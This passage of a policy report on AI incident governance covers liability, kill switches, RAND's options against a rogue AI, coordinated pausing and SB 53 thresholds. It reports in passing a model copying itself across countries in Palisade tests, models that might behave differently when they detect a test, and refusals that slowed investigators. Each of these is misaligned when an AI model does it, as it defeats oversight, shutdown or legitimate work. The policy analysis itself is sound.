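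Even strict liability has a limit, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with $20 billion takes a 1 per cent risk of causing $150 billion of damage. The expected cost to society is $1.5 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $200 million. It would refuse to spend $300 million on a precaution that removed the risk, even though society as a whole would gain.

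Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap if insurers charged careless developers more. That may work for ordinary accidents, and insurers could demand an audit before offering cover. But if many businesses depend on one model, insurers face the same mass claims as with a worm. They also have few past claims to base prices on. Liability and insurance therefore look more useful for frequent, limited harms than for the catastrophes that SB 53 defines.

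### Emergency response

In an outbreak, a response team first needs to know who can stop it. When the AI model involved runs on its developer's computers, the developer can, but regulators often can't quickly order it to do so. An EU panel of independent scientists can issue an alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union. An alert may lead the EU's AI Office to evaluate the model, but the panel can't demand access or action itself, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains. For risky AI systems more generally, the AI Act sets a period for corrective action but no deadline for the authority to decide to require it. CISA, by contrast, took only a day to issue its Exchange order.

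New York is considering requiring "kill switches" that would isolate or shut down an out-of-control advanced model, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). A switch reaches only the copies that the developer knows about, and in July OpenAI took ten days to find every running version of its model. A rule on kill switches should therefore also require an up-to-date list of running copies and regular drills to show that the switch works. Such a rule would not help with an open-weight model running on other people's machines.

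Vermeer of RAND looked at that harder case in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He considered releasing other software to hunt the AI down, shutting off the global Internet, and disabling electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude nuclear explosions. None looks like a dependable remedy. Hunting software could itself do damage, as the repair worm Welchia did. An Internet shutdown would cut defenders off from one another, repeating on a global scale the mistake many sites made in 1988. The electromagnetic pulse would destroy much of what the defenders were trying to save. Smaller measures look better if they come early. For example, Internet providers could isolate infected devices while there are still only thousands.

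Early action across borders requires governments to talk to each other. The United States and China have a channel for AI incidents, announced on 25 September 2026. It resembles the emergency telephone lines that experts recommended after the Morris worm, and it could keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. But a government can pass on only what it knows, so the channel will be much more useful if developers must report incidents quickly to their own governments.

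### Coordinated pauses

In 1988 a site could disconnect its computers while somebody worked on a fix. Alaga and Schuett propose something comparable for AI developers in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023):

1. Developers or outsiders test the most capable models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. It notifies the other developers, and they pause related work too.
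4. The developers analyse the danger and prepare safeguards.
5. They resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Developers could do this voluntarily, through a contract with one another or an auditor they all hire, or a law could require it. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack shows that a company will sometimes stop valuable work. But that was easier than the proposed scheme, because OpenAI was responding to its own model's behaviour and nobody asked its rivals to stop because of a failure at another company.

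Whether promises to pause would be enough depends on how much a developer gains by getting ahead. Suppose two developers each gain 5 if both pause and nothing if neither does, and a developer that pauses alone loses 10. If carrying on while the other pauses is worth 8, each will carry on whatever it expects the other to do, and only enforcement can get them to pause. If it is worth only 3, because the danger would hit the leader as well, a believable promise is enough. Developers who think a disaster is unlikely will tend to think they are in the first situation.

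Competition law is another obstacle, since an agreement among rivals to hold back a product can look like a cartel. A law or an independent auditor would reduce this risk. The scheme also depends on reliable tests, and a model could pass by behaving differently when it detects one. A pause has no clear end if nobody knows how to repair the fault, whereas the sites that disconnected in 1988 needed to wait only days. The case for a pause is strongest when developers have a specific task to finish, such as securing their test networks or giving software makers time to patch.

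### Small companies and slower defenders

Critics object that such rules, like technical standards, weigh more heavily on small firms. SB 53 partly addresses this by reserving the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, counting affiliated companies. Smaller developers of frontier models still have to report incidents, but this is a light burden compared with an independent audit, since the report needs only a date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and a note on whether it involved internal use.

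The exemptions can also leave out models that are able to copy themselves. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 27 billion parameters, the size of the one that copied itself across four countries in the Palisade tests, would need about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations even for 100 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the threshold. California's legislature anticipated this, noting in the law that models from smaller companies may one day need further legislation. The state must also review its definitions every year from 2027. A threshold based on tested abilities would fit the danger better, but developers couldn't know before training whether the law would apply to them.

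Head starts raise a different fairness problem, because early access helps the chosen companies protect their own products and lets the security companies among them sell better services than rivals without access. Anthropic initially gave about 150 organisations access to Mythos, far more than the seven in the survey, but that still excluded nearly every hospital and small software maker. The advantage is easier to justify if it is short, the criteria for joining are public, and members must share what they find about other people's software.

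There is good evidence that safeguards slow defenders, since refusals forced Hugging Face's investigators to switch models in July. Developers can reply that refusals also stop criminals who claim to be investigators. Vetting response teams and likely victims would meet both concerns, but it would have to happen before an attack because nobody can complete the paperwork while intruders are inside the network. Vetting would help large organisations first, so national response teams would also need access on behalf of everyone else.

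Developers also complain about having to follow different rules in each state. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard". For incident reporting, SB 53 already allows California to let developers follow a federal rule instead if it is at least equivalent, even if that rule doesn't require a separate report to the state. Filing one national report would save developers work in an emergency. If the state laws were removed before such a rule existed, officials would have to rely on what companies chose to disclose about incidents.
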